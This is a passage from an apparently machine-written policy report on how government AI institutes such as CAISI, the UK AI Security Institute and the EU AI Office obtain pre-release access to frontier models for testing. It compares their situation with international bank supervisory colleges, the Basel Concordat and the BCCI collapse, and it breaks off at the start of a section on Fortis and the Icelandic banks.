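# Coordinating national regulators' access to a frontier AI model before its release

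## Who tests frontier models before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan a chemistry experiment. The term has no fixed threshold, so a model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary the next. A handful of companies, most of them American, build nearly all of these models. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the majority of the most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's legal reach. Nearly every other government is in the same position.

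Several governments now want to test frontier models before the public can use them, and some have set up AI institutes to do so. These are government bodies that test AI models, with or without legal powers. Access has depended mostly on developers' consent, and during 2026 it was uneven and sometimes short-lived.

### What testers learn before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to prevent harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or filtering out certain answers. To test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, for example, testers first decide what they want to know, such as whether it can find software flaws or can also combine several into a working attack. They choose or build tasks with checkable answers, run the model on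 them many times and score the results. Much of the work is elicitation, the search for the instructions, software tools and computing budget that bring out the model's best performance. A badly elicited model looks weaker than it is, and two institutes using different settings can get different scores from the same model.

Pre-deployment access is the permission and the technical means to test a model before its developer releases it. "Deployment" is a slightly awkward word here, because a company may use a new model internally well before customers see it. A test before release can therefore come long after the company has started using the model. The Commons committee treats weak controls on that internal use as a separate gap in British policy.

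Testing before release matters most because people can still act on the results. If testers find a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it before attackers have the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. If the model turns out to be unusually good at finding holes in software, a government can start patching its own systems before release. The developer can also still decide to hold the model back. With open-weight models, that option ends at release, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall those copies. Testing an open-weight model after release can therefore do little more than warn people.

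Some of what testers value depends more on the kind of access they get than on when they get it. A developer can give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets them measure what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. Ordinary users never get this version. The developer could also supply it after release, and an institute that has only the public product will learn less whenever it tests.

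### Three public bodies and their legal footing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to block a release. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

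NIST has reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include assessments done after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer. The working terms matter more to other governments. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across the US government may take part, and testing can happen in classified environments. One stated purpose is to give the government a clear view of international AI competition. These arrangements are meant to inform the US government, and results from a classified test are hard to share with a foreign partner even when everyone is willing.

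CAISI has since become a less steady partner. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents on testing agreements use the old name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House finalised a wider federal framework for testing frontier models in August. That framework is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not released it.

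The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, and the British AI minister said in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it has over a hundred technical experts. Its legal footing is no stronger than CAISI's, and it cannot compel a company to share a model. AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry. Responsibility for it moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office on 22 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Older descriptions, some of them still on AISI's website, name the previous department. The Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and the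 company disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of guaranteed action would remain a problem even if every developer gave AISI access.

On 19 October 2026 the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Smith was writing to criticise the clause and may have read it as broadly as possible. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more narrowly, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. A month later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model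 access among ten gaps in the British framework.

The European Union has a regulator, meaning a public body that can legally require something of a developer. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the parts of the AI Act (the Union's 2024 law on AI) that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ultimately restrict the model's supply in the Union. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model there, so the AI Office does not automatically get access to models before release.

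CAISI and AISI only test models, so they have to offer developers something in return for access, such as skilled testers at no charge or government knowledge of weapons and hacking that no private firm could lawfully hold. A developer can be candid with them because a bad result carries no legal penalty, but it can also refuse access, or grant it for one model and not the next. The AI Office has a stronger claim to access because the Commission might have to restrict a model, and would need evidence that could survive a challenge in court. A summary from the developer or a foreign institute may not be enough. But the power to restrict a model also gives developers a reason for caution, since anything they show a regulator early could end up in an enforcement file. Developers may therefore volunteer the least information to the body with the best legal case for access. Any arrangement that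 includes both kinds of body has to settle what the regulator may do with findings it receives through a testing institute.

### The international network of institutes

The institutes already have a common forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its current name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

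The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has a remit covering testing methods. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 around the completion of its first guidance document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as advice for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable between testers, and improve elicitation step by step, as well as what records to keep. A separate list in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations.

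Common testing methods let institutes that test the same model compare results instead of arguing about settings. But the remit of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not include obtaining models for its members, and membership does not entitle an institute to access from any developer. Members' resources also differ greatly. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed joint funding for a secretariat and for working groups whose members lack resources, which suggests that the network started with little central administration.

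### What each extra tester adds and costs

A developer deciding how many governments' testing institutes to admit has to weigh the chance of finding flaws against the risk of leaks. As an invented example, suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each institute independently has a 50% chance of finding it and a 2% risk of leaking something important. The chance that at least one institute finds the flaw is 75% with two institutes, about 94% with four and 99.9% with ten. The risk of at least one leak is nearly 8% with four institutes and about 18% with ten. Adding a second institute raises the chance of detection by 25 percentage points and the risk of a leak by about 2. Adding a tenth raises the chance of detection by only 0.1 points and the risk of a leak by a little under 2.

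It is too optimistic to assume that the institutes' tests are independent. Institutes read the same research, borrow each other's software and now follow common guidance, so a flaw that one misses will often escape the next. But a tester with an unusual speciality can be as useful as several similar ones. A Kenyan or Korean institute, for example, might try a model in languages that nobody else has thought to test. France's institute, in a paper that the AI Security Institute summarises, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. A group can ask the same questions when deciding whether it needs another member.

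Two or three good testers may therefore learn nearly as much about a model as ten would. But a government that must tell its hospitals or power companies whether to rely on a model will want its own evidence, because another country's assurance is only as good as that country's institute. Critics of the White House's new role in CAISI told the Associated Press they feared that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. A foreign government that relied on CAISI alone would have the same worry. Such a government may trust only its own institute's report, even if that institute finds nothing new.

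Each tester also adds work for the developer. Engineers have to set up secure access and answer questions in the weeks before a launch, when they have the least time. Testing by one institute after another delays the release, while simultaneous testing means the developer has to support them all at once. Host governments also have reasons to dislike delay. Smith points out that Britain depends on foreign models for its cyber defence, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction. The percentages by themselves can't distinguish the effect of regulation from that of companies' commercial plans, and they don't measure the effect of testing in particular.

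Leaks could involve the model itself, a method for defeating its safeguards, or the test questions, which lose their value once a developer trains on them. Canada's institute argues within the network for as much openness as possible but makes an exception for weapons-related and cyber test data and for ways around safeguards. Laws may also limit which countries a government can share information with. The British bill, according to Telecompaper, would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). That rule concerns information under the bill rather than model tests, but if it were applied to the network, it would exclude Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, four of the ten members.

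Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An international bank has a home country, where it has its headquarters and chief supervisor, and host countries, where it also operates. Its supervisors often form a supervisory college, a standing group normally chaired by the home supervisor, so that they can share information without each examining the whole bank. No frontier model has such a college. For most frontier models, the home country would be the United States, and the hosts would be the other countries where people use them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a home bank supervisor can give its bank orders, whereas CAISI depends on the consent of the companies it tests. The regulator with power over the models is in a host, the European Union.

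## How bank supervisors share oversight of one international bank

An international bank does business through offices and companies in many countries, and no single supervisor can see all of that business well. For example, a bank might have its head office in country A, a branch in country B and a subsidiary in country C. The branch is legally part of the bank, while the subsidiary is a separate company that the bank wholly or mostly owns. The supervisor in A can examine the head office but needs C's cooperation to look closely at the subsidiary's loans, and C's bank secrecy law may keep some records out of its reach. The supervisor in C can inspect the subsidiary, but it can't tell from there whether the parent could keep its promise to send money if the subsidiary runs short.

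Since the 1970s, an international bank's supervisors have tried to divide the work and exchange what they find. If each supervisor tried to examine the whole bank, the bank would have to answer the same questions several times, and some supervisors would still face legal barriers.

### How the Concordat divided the work

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a committee of national bank supervisors, issued the first agreed guidelines on cooperation between national authorities. These were set out in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), usually called the Concordat. The Committee replaced it with a revised Concordat, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), mainly because central bank governors had since accepted the idea of consolidated supervision, which means judging a bank on its worldwide business taken together.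 When supervisors looked at each establishment separately, as they had before, a bank could keep its problems in places where no one was assessing its combined business.

The 1983 text starts from the principles that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. It then divides supervision by type of risk and type of establishment. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay those debts as they fall due.

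| | Branch | Subsidiary | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Mainly home | Home and host jointly | Normally the country of incorporation |
| Liquidity | Mainly host | Mainly host | Mainly the country of incorporation |
| Foreign exchange | Home and host jointly | Home and host jointly | Home and host jointly |

The home supervisor takes the lead on a branch's solvency because the branch and its parent are the same company, so the branch can't be insolvent while the parent is sound. The host takes the lead on a branch's liquidity because it knows the local money market and local rules. A subsidiary has its own capital and can fail by itself, which concerns the host, but its losses can also drain the parent, which concerns the home supervisor.

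The table uses the word "mainly" because the Committee described the two sets of responsibilities as overlapping. The home supervisor still watches liquidity across the whole group, since head office often controls a branch's cash directly, and the host still monitors the general soundness of branches. Each supervisor may therefore assume the other is watching. To prevent this, the Committee wanted the host to tell the home supervisor immediately when a foreign establishment is in serious trouble, and the home supervisor to tell the host when serious trouble at the parent is likely to spread.

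The Concordat also covers cases where either the home or the host supervisor is inadequate. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home supervisor should extend its own as far as is practicable, or discourage the bank from staying in that country. A host that finds the home supervisor inadequate can impose conditions on the bank or keep it out. Before a foreign bank does business in a country, that country must be satisfied with how the home country supervises it, according to the summary in GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office.

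Neither version of the Concordat was law, and the Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) describes both as recommended guidelines that members agreed to work towards with the means available to them.

### The seven principles for colleges

The Concordat sets out which supervisor is responsible for what, but it creates no standing group where all of a bank's supervisors meet. Supervisors had long dealt with each other in pairs or small groups. Many formalised these contacts as supervisory colleges only in the years just before the 2008 financial crisis, and more did so afterwards. The Basel Committee's *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010) gave the colleges a common pattern. The Committee revised the document in light of experience, and the revised version, *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014),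 is still the current international guidance.

Principle 1 sets the fairly modest objective that a college should help its members understand the risks and weak points of one banking group through continuous and confidential exchange. The college's work includes emails, calls and a shared secure website as well as the annual meeting. Outside the EU, colleges generally don't take decisions, and every member keeps its own legal duties.

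Principle 2, on structure, addresses the hardest trade-off, which is that host supervisors want to take part, but the Committee observed that members may share information less effectively as a college grows. Its usual solution is two layers. A core college brings together the few supervisors, possibly only two, responsible for the main risk-taking parts of the bank. A "universal" college includes a wider set of hosts, though not necessarily all of them. Smaller groups can also form around one region or one type of risk.

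The home supervisor designs these arrangements and chooses the members at its discretion. The Committee suggests that it consider both the country's importance to the bank and the bank's importance to the country, since a subsidiary that is a tiny part of the group may run a large part of a small country's payment system. The guidance gives an excluded host supervisor no way to appeal, but the home supervisor should explain the exclusion if asked and consider other ways to keep that host informed, such as bilateral contact or a workshop.

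Under Principle 3, college members should promptly share what they know about the bank's main risks. The Committee's examples include risk assessments, stress test results, organisation charts and auditors' findings. The core college normally gets more detail, and some items, such as the bank's capital and liquidity plans, may be shared only within it. But if a decision in a smaller group affects a host supervisor outside it, the home supervisor should tell that host in good time. One home supervisor sends hosts a quarterly newsletter about the bank, which keeps those outside the core college informed with little effort.

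Supervisors share most information under memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written statements of how the parties will cooperate, typically between two supervisors at a time. The Committee describes an MoU as a promise of intent that is not necessarily legally binding, and it can't override national secrecy laws. The Committee also advises against making the text too prescriptive, because this may limit what supervisors can tell each other. Where no MoU exists, members should still share whatever the law allows.

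Under Principle 4, the means of communication should be secure, easy to use and suited to members in distant time zones. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year.

Supervisors do joint work, the subject of Principle 5, only by agreement. The best-developed example is the review of banks' internal models (the formulas a bank uses to estimate its own risks, not AI models). Several supervisors may have to approve the same formulas, so they split the checking and discuss a draft assessment. A host supervisor that relies on a colleague's inspection is still responsible for its own approval. The members who do the work should agree in advance how much of the result to share with the rest of the college.

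Principle 6 covers dealings with the bank. The home supervisor talks to the parent, and each host talks to the local operation. The college agrees beforehand what feedback to give the bank, so that the messages don't contradict each other. Requests for information about the group go through the home supervisor. If a host can't get what it needs from local managers, it asks the home supervisor, who should try to help. The college can also invite the bank's managers to present their plans and answer questions.

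Principle 7 covers preparing for a crisis. The largest banks have a crisis management group as well as a college. This group plans for the bank's recovery (how it would rescue itself) and its resolution (how authorities would restructure it or wind it down). The college handles a bank that is operating normally, and the crisis management group takes over as the bank nears the point where it can't survive. The Committee admits that the timing of this handover is unclear and depends on the home supervisor's judgment. If a host supervisor belongs to the college but not to the crisis management group, the home supervisor should keep it informed about the planning if a crisis could seriously affect that host. For banks with no such group, the college writes the crisis plan and sets out who does what, including central banks and finance ministries.

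The 2010 version had eight principles (Basel Committee, 2010). The revision dropped the one on the stability of the financial system as a whole. The Committee concluded that colleges exist to discuss individual banks and were never meant as the main place to coordinate wider policy, so it moved the useful parts into other principles. It also renamed "crisis management" as "crisis preparedness", because separate crisis management groups now existed. The other changes mostly favour host supervisors. Home supervisors still choose a college's members but should now be more open about how they do so, and both sides should put enough staff and systems into a two-way exchange.

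The Basel Committee (2017) reported that supervisory colleges had improved since 2015 at sharing information, assessing risk together and preparing for crises, but that legal limits, scarce staff and different expectations among home and host supervisors still hindered them.

### One year in a college

The Basel principles set no calendar, so the yearly cycle is easiest to follow in the EU, where two regulations lay it out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) covers membership and the information members exchange, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) sets the procedure. Both entered into force on 28 August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a site that follows financial regulation. They replaced rules from 2016.

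The cycle starts with a map of the bank. The home supervisor (the "consolidating supervisor" in EU law) lists the group's institutions, branches and other financial companies, and records how important each one is and which authority supervises it. It sends a draft to the other supervisors for comment and updates the map at least once a year.

A subsidiary can be important to its host country but close to trivial for its group. Suppose the invented bank has €500 billion in assets, and its subsidiary in C, a small EU country, holds €3 billion of those assets and 8% of the country's deposits. The EU treats a share of deposits above 2% as one sign that a bank matters to its host country, and the subsidiary meets that test. To count as important to the group, it would need more than 1% of the group's assets, including off-balance-sheet commitments, but it has only 0.6%.

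Next, the home supervisor chooses and invites the members. It must invite the supervisors of all the bank's EU subsidiaries, so C gets a seat despite the small share. B gets one only if its branch counts as significant. An authority that doesn't object by the deadline becomes a member automatically. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent bank supervision, is also a member.

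Other bodies can join as observers, who attend only the parts of a meeting that concern them. Supervisors from outside the EU can join this way if their secrecy rules are as strict as the EU's. Existing members see the list of proposed observers first and can object to any the law doesn't require.

If C were outside the EU, it would have a much weaker claim to a seat. The home supervisor would have to invite it only if the subsidiary passed the 1% test, regardless of the 8% share of C's deposits. A small country that depends heavily on one foreign AI model could be left out in the same way if testing partners were chosen by their share of the developer's business.

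The college then needs a written agreement. The home supervisor drafts it from a common template, asks members for comments and explains, where necessary, why it has not adopted a suggestion. The agreement must cover at least 16 matters, including secure channels, the treatment of confidential information, deadlines for sending out meeting papers and what happens when a member leaves. It also defines the kinds of bad event that members must alert each other about. An annex lists contacts, with out-of-hours numbers. The members can test the arrangements with a simulated crisis. Most of this work happens once, because in later years the members review and amend the existing agreement.

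Once the agreement is in place, the members exchange data on a list of indicators they have already chosen. The list covers at least capital and leverage, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profitability and concentration of risk. C's supervisor sends the figures for the bank's subsidiary there to the home supervisor, who sends back every member's figures and the group totals. They do this at least once a year, and again without delay if something goes badly wrong. The indicators come from reports that banks already file in a standard EU format, so the supervisors don't have to agree on definitions or ask the bank for new figures.

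The members of the college assess the bank's risks together. Each supervisor brings stress test results, relevant inspection findings, and the results of its own annual review of the bank's business model, management, capital and liquidity. The home supervisor combines these in a risk report on the whole group and another on its liquidity. The college must normally meet at least once a year, and members should get the papers well in advance.

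Once the decisions are made, the home supervisor sends them to the parent bank in a document that gives the full reasons. The members then draw up the next examination programme, which records who will inspect what and when, and the cycle begins again with an updated map.

College meetings don't always work as intended. EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) lists 47 colleges in the European Economic Area, and EBA staff followed six of them closely during 2025, attending nine meetings. They judged cooperation good overall, and most of the six colleges invited the bank to present and take questions. But papers sometimes arrived shortly before the meeting, and members tended to go through the bank one entity at a time, with less discussion of risks to the group as a whole. The home supervisor sometimes supplied most of the information and raised most of the challenges, while host supervisors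 were rather passive. The EBA had chosen these six partly because it expected room for improvement, so the other 41 may well do better.

### When supervisors must agree

Under the Basel pattern, the cycle ends with a shared view of the bank, and each supervisor then makes its own decisions. The EU made the college compulsory and gave it decisions to make. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires the home supervisor to set up and chair the college. The home supervisor decides which authorities attend each meeting, but must keep all members fully informed of what happens there. A member that objects to how the college works can refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA).

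The most important decision concerns capital, the money from shareholders and other investors that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer. Supervisors can require a particular bank to hold more capital than the general legal minimum. Article 113 of the directive, as amended in 2019, obliges the home supervisor and the supervisors of the EU subsidiaries to do everything in their power to agree on that extra amount, both for the group and for each company in it. They have four months after the home supervisor submits the group risk report. They make similar joint decisions on liquidity.

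In the invented case, suppose C's supervisor wants the subsidiary to hold extra capital equal to 3% of its risk-weighted assets, and the home supervisor thinks 2% is enough. C's supervisor can require the home supervisor to consult the EBA. The EBA's advice isn't binding, but the supervisors must consider it and explain any significant departure from it. If they still disagree, either one can formally refer the matter to the EBA within the four months, provided they haven't yet reached a joint decision. Both must then wait for the EBA's ruling, which is due within one month, and decide in line with it.

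If nobody refers the dispute and the four months run out, the home supervisor sets the requirement for the group as a whole after considering C's risk assessment. C's supervisor sets the requirement for the subsidiary after considering the home supervisor's reservations, and can choose its 3%. Each has to give full reasons, and all the authorities concerned must recognise and apply both decisions. The members update the decisions every year. In exceptional circumstances a subsidiary's supervisor can ask for an earlier change.

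This default protects the host quite well, because the home supervisor can't impose a lower figure on C by waiting for the deadline, even though it chairs the college and writes the group report. C can't decide how much capital the whole group needs. Both know that a referral would hand the decision to a third party, which probably encourages them to settle.

No supervisor asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to mediate in 2025, but that is weak evidence that the process works well. Members may settle their differences early, or host supervisors may seldom press their objections. In some of the colleges the EBA observed, members agreed parts of the joint decision mainly in writing, with little discussion of the figures.

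The joint decision also does not bind supervisors from outside the European Economic Area, although they can contribute to the risk assessment and comment on the proposed requirements. The EU can compel its own supervisors to agree because they share laws and an agency that can settle their disputes. The United States, Britain and the EU share neither for AI, so any arrangement among them would start from the weaker Basel pattern.

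### What has a counterpart in model testing

The Concordat works because a bank has parts in particular places, and the local supervisor usually knows its part best. A frontier model isn't divided by location. Unless the developer supplies different versions, the same trained model answers questions in Nairobi and Lisbon, and a trick that defeats its safeguards in one will generally work in the other. A model used abroad therefore resembles a bank's foreign branch, whose solvency supervisors can't separate from its parent's. The Concordat's reasoning would give the home country the lead in testing what the model can do. For most frontier models that would fall to CAISI, which lacks a home bank supervisor's power to give orders. Host countries would have the better claim to local questions, such as how the model behaves in their languages or with the software that runs their public services.

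The other large difference is time. Bank supervisors meet about the same bank year after year, so a member that withholds information has to face the others at the next meeting. The test of a model before release may last only a few weeks. If a developer allowed three weeks (an invented figure), that would be less than a fifth of the four months in the EU's timetable for a college. A college set up for each new model would barely have finished choosing its members before the release.

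The slow steps don't depend on the model, though, so institutes could choose the members, write the agreement and set the indicators before a developer has anything to test, and keep the same group for its next model. A college for models would therefore have to form around the developer, as a bank's college forms around the bank. It would also get some of the benefit of repeated dealings, because the big developers release new models often.

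The table compares the main features of bank supervision with the state of model testing in 2026.

| Feature of bank supervision | Counterpart in model testing? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| A home supervisor that can give the firm orders | No | CAISI tests under voluntary agreements and can't block a release. |
| Host supervisors with power over local business | In part | The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute can't compel a developer to share one. |
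| Branches and subsidiaries that supervisors can divide by country | No | The same model is available in many countries. Testers could divide the work by subject or language. |
| Supervision of the same firm over many years | In part | Tests of one model may be short, but a developer and an institute can work together on model after model. |
| A standing college for each firm, with a core and a wider group | No | The international network of institutes works on testing methods and does not obtain models for its members. |
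| Agreed indicators drawn from standard reports | In part | The network has published guidance on comparable tests, but developers file no standard report with all the institutes. |
| Joint inspections and shared checking | Possible | Institutes could split tests and pool the results if the developer and their own laws allowed it. |
| One coordinated message to the firm | Possible | A lead institute could collect findings and pass them to the developer, but no institute has that role. |
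| A joint decision with a deadline | No | CAISI and the UK institute have no requirement to set. The Commission's powers in the EU are its own. |
| A mediator whose ruling binds both sides | No | No body can settle a dispute between institutes over access or findings. |
| A separate group for crises | No | No frontier model has a standing crisis group of the governments whose people use it. |

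## When bank supervisors have withheld information from each other

The Concordat relies on home and host supervisors warning each other of serious trouble. They have little to lose by doing so while a bank is healthy, but when it is close to failing, the supervisor with the worst news also has reasons to withhold it. The best-documented case is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which supervisors shut down in July 1991 after what British ministers called the largest fraud in banking history. BCCI's supervisory college had been meeting for three years by then.

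### A bank its home supervisor could not see

BCCI's holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and did little business in either place. The Treasury minister Anthony Nelson told the British House of Commons that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman bank had 63 branches in 28 (Hansard, 1992). Other companies in the group ran another 255 offices. Until late 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so no outside firm checked the accounts of the whole group.

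BCCI's managers worked in London. The Bank of England, which then supervised banks in Britain, apparently realised this only in December 1985, when its examiners spent a week inside BCCI. One official wrote in a memo afterwards that the real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee quoted the memo in *The Regulators*, a chapter of their report on BCCI.

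As home supervisor under the Concordat, Luxembourg had the lead in supervising the solvency of the London branches. But 98% of the group's activity lay outside its jurisdiction, and it had no right to obtain the records BCCI kept in Britain. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI form a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its directors, later told MPs, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

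The Bank of England had distrusted BCCI since the 1970s. It stopped BCCI from opening more British branches in 1978 and refused it full banking status in 1980. These measures restricted BCCI's business in Britain but didn't help any supervisor see more of the rest of the group. Luxembourg was nominally the home supervisor but lacked the means to do the job. CAISI would have a milder version of the same problem if it led a college for American models, because it can't make a developer open its records.

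### What the college saw

Luxembourg pressed for a college of supervisors because nobody would take over from it. Supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland first met in April 1988, according to the Senate investigators, or in May, according to a government answer in Hansard (1991). According to that answer, the supervisors had wanted for some time to monitor the group as a whole, and this became easier once BCCI appointed a single auditor, Price Waterhouse.

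The college saw part of the problem. At the first meeting, its members discussed BCCI's very large loans with four of the bank's officials and three partners from Price Waterhouse. Some of the loans had gone to the shareholders of CCAH, the holding company of First American, a Washington bank. BCCI secretly controlled First American by using these shareholders as fronts. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and also supervises banks, had allowed the shareholders to buy First American in 1981 only after being assured that BCCI was not behind the purchase.

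Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British government's inquiry into BCCI's supervision, found that the college did not examine the large loans in detail or ask for a timetable for reducing them. It discussed CCAH briefly and reached no conclusion. The members also considered admitting more supervisors, perhaps including the Americans. BCCI's chief executive, Swaleh Naqvi, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable. He had a stronger reason to keep the Federal Reserve out, because it needed to know about the loans to CCAH's shareholders.

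In the spring of 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. According to the Senate investigators, neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any particular action, and Price Waterhouse certified the accounts again. The college failed in these two years even though its members had enough information to ask much harder questions. None of them was responsible for the whole bank, and each worried mainly about the part in its own country.

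In April 1990, Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful" and that it could not determine the extent of the fraud. The Bank could close BCCI or look for someone to rescue it. The government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had billions tied up with BCCI, agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee its losses. The Bank and the Luxembourg supervisor let BCCI carry on, and Price Waterhouse signed the accounts again. Over the following year, the supervisors worked on a plan to turn BCCI into three separate banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The Senate investigators harshly criticized this plan because BCCI had escaped supervision by splitting itself between countries.

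### How the Federal Reserve found out

According to *The Regulators*, a Bank of England official informally mentioned to the Federal Reserve in December 1989 that BCCI had lent money to some of First American's shareholders. Early in 1990, the Federal Reserve asked the Bank for details. The Bank replied that it was having trouble getting the information and would keep trying.

According to the Senate investigators, the Bank of England knew by the spring of 1990 that BCCI had lent $850 million against CCAH's shares. They concluded that the Bank kept this from the Federal Reserve because disclosure might have started a run on BCCI and wrecked the rescue. The Federal Reserve heard about the loans in November from the Manhattan District Attorney's office, which had its own source. An examiner read the auditor's report in London on 10 December, and the Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation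 on 3 January 1991. The investigators put the delay at about eight months.

The Bank's governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, argued for silence, telling MPs that even a hint that something was wrong would be "the kiss of death" for a bank. He was talking about public warnings, but the Federal Reserve would have had to act even on a confidential one, and depositors would have noticed. A supervisor that wants to keep a bank open may therefore be reluctant to confide even in another supervisor who would keep the information secret.

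Bingham criticized the Bank less harshly than the Senate investigators did. According to the Chancellor's summary of his findings (Hansard, 1992), he cleared the Bank of bad faith, conspiracy and cover-up. He thought the Bank had not grasped the scale of the fraud until June 1991, partly because Price Waterhouse and the Abu Dhabi shareholders had not told it plainly enough. He also thought the Bank had failed to follow up the warnings it did get and had relied on Luxembourg for too long. The Independent quotes a further criticism, that the Bank considerably exaggerated the legal conditions for acting.

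Bingham had the Bank's papers and judged only the British authorities, whereas the Senate investigators had close cooperation from the Federal Reserve, which had an obvious interest in showing that others had withheld information from it. The college's own documents are harder to obtain. After the closure, the Chancellor cited the secrecy provisions of the Banking Act in refusing to publish a report that the college was said to have commissioned in September 1990 (Hansard, 1991). The Bank's motives remain in dispute, but the governor accepted that the Bank had learned of false or deceitful transactions from Price Waterhouse's reports of April and October 1990. He said he had thought there were too few of them to justify closing BCCI. If he was being honest, the Bank failed at least partly because it misunderstood the information it had, and an agreement to share information does not correct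 that kind of mistake.

US agencies also failed to share information with each other. The CIA told the Treasury in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, and in May 1989 it shared its information again with several departments and the FBI. None of them told the Federal Reserve. A foreign institute that works with CAISI shouldn't assume that CAISI knows everything the rest of the US government knows about a model.

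Nelson gave the college some credit, telling the Commons that the fraud began to come to light only once BCCI had a single auditor and its supervisors had started meeting. The auditor probably deserves most of that credit. Price Waterhouse's draft report of June 1991 finally persuaded the Bank to close BCCI, and by then the District Attorney was close to indicting it anyway. Bingham thought that insisting on a simpler structure years earlier might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it sooner, though he said he could only speculate about how much would have changed. The international rules that let host countries shut out banks like BCCI came after the collapse.

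### Fortis and the Icelandic banks in 2008

BCCI was an unusually hard test for a college of supervisors because its managers set out to deceive them. The banks that failed in 2008 were more ordinary cases.

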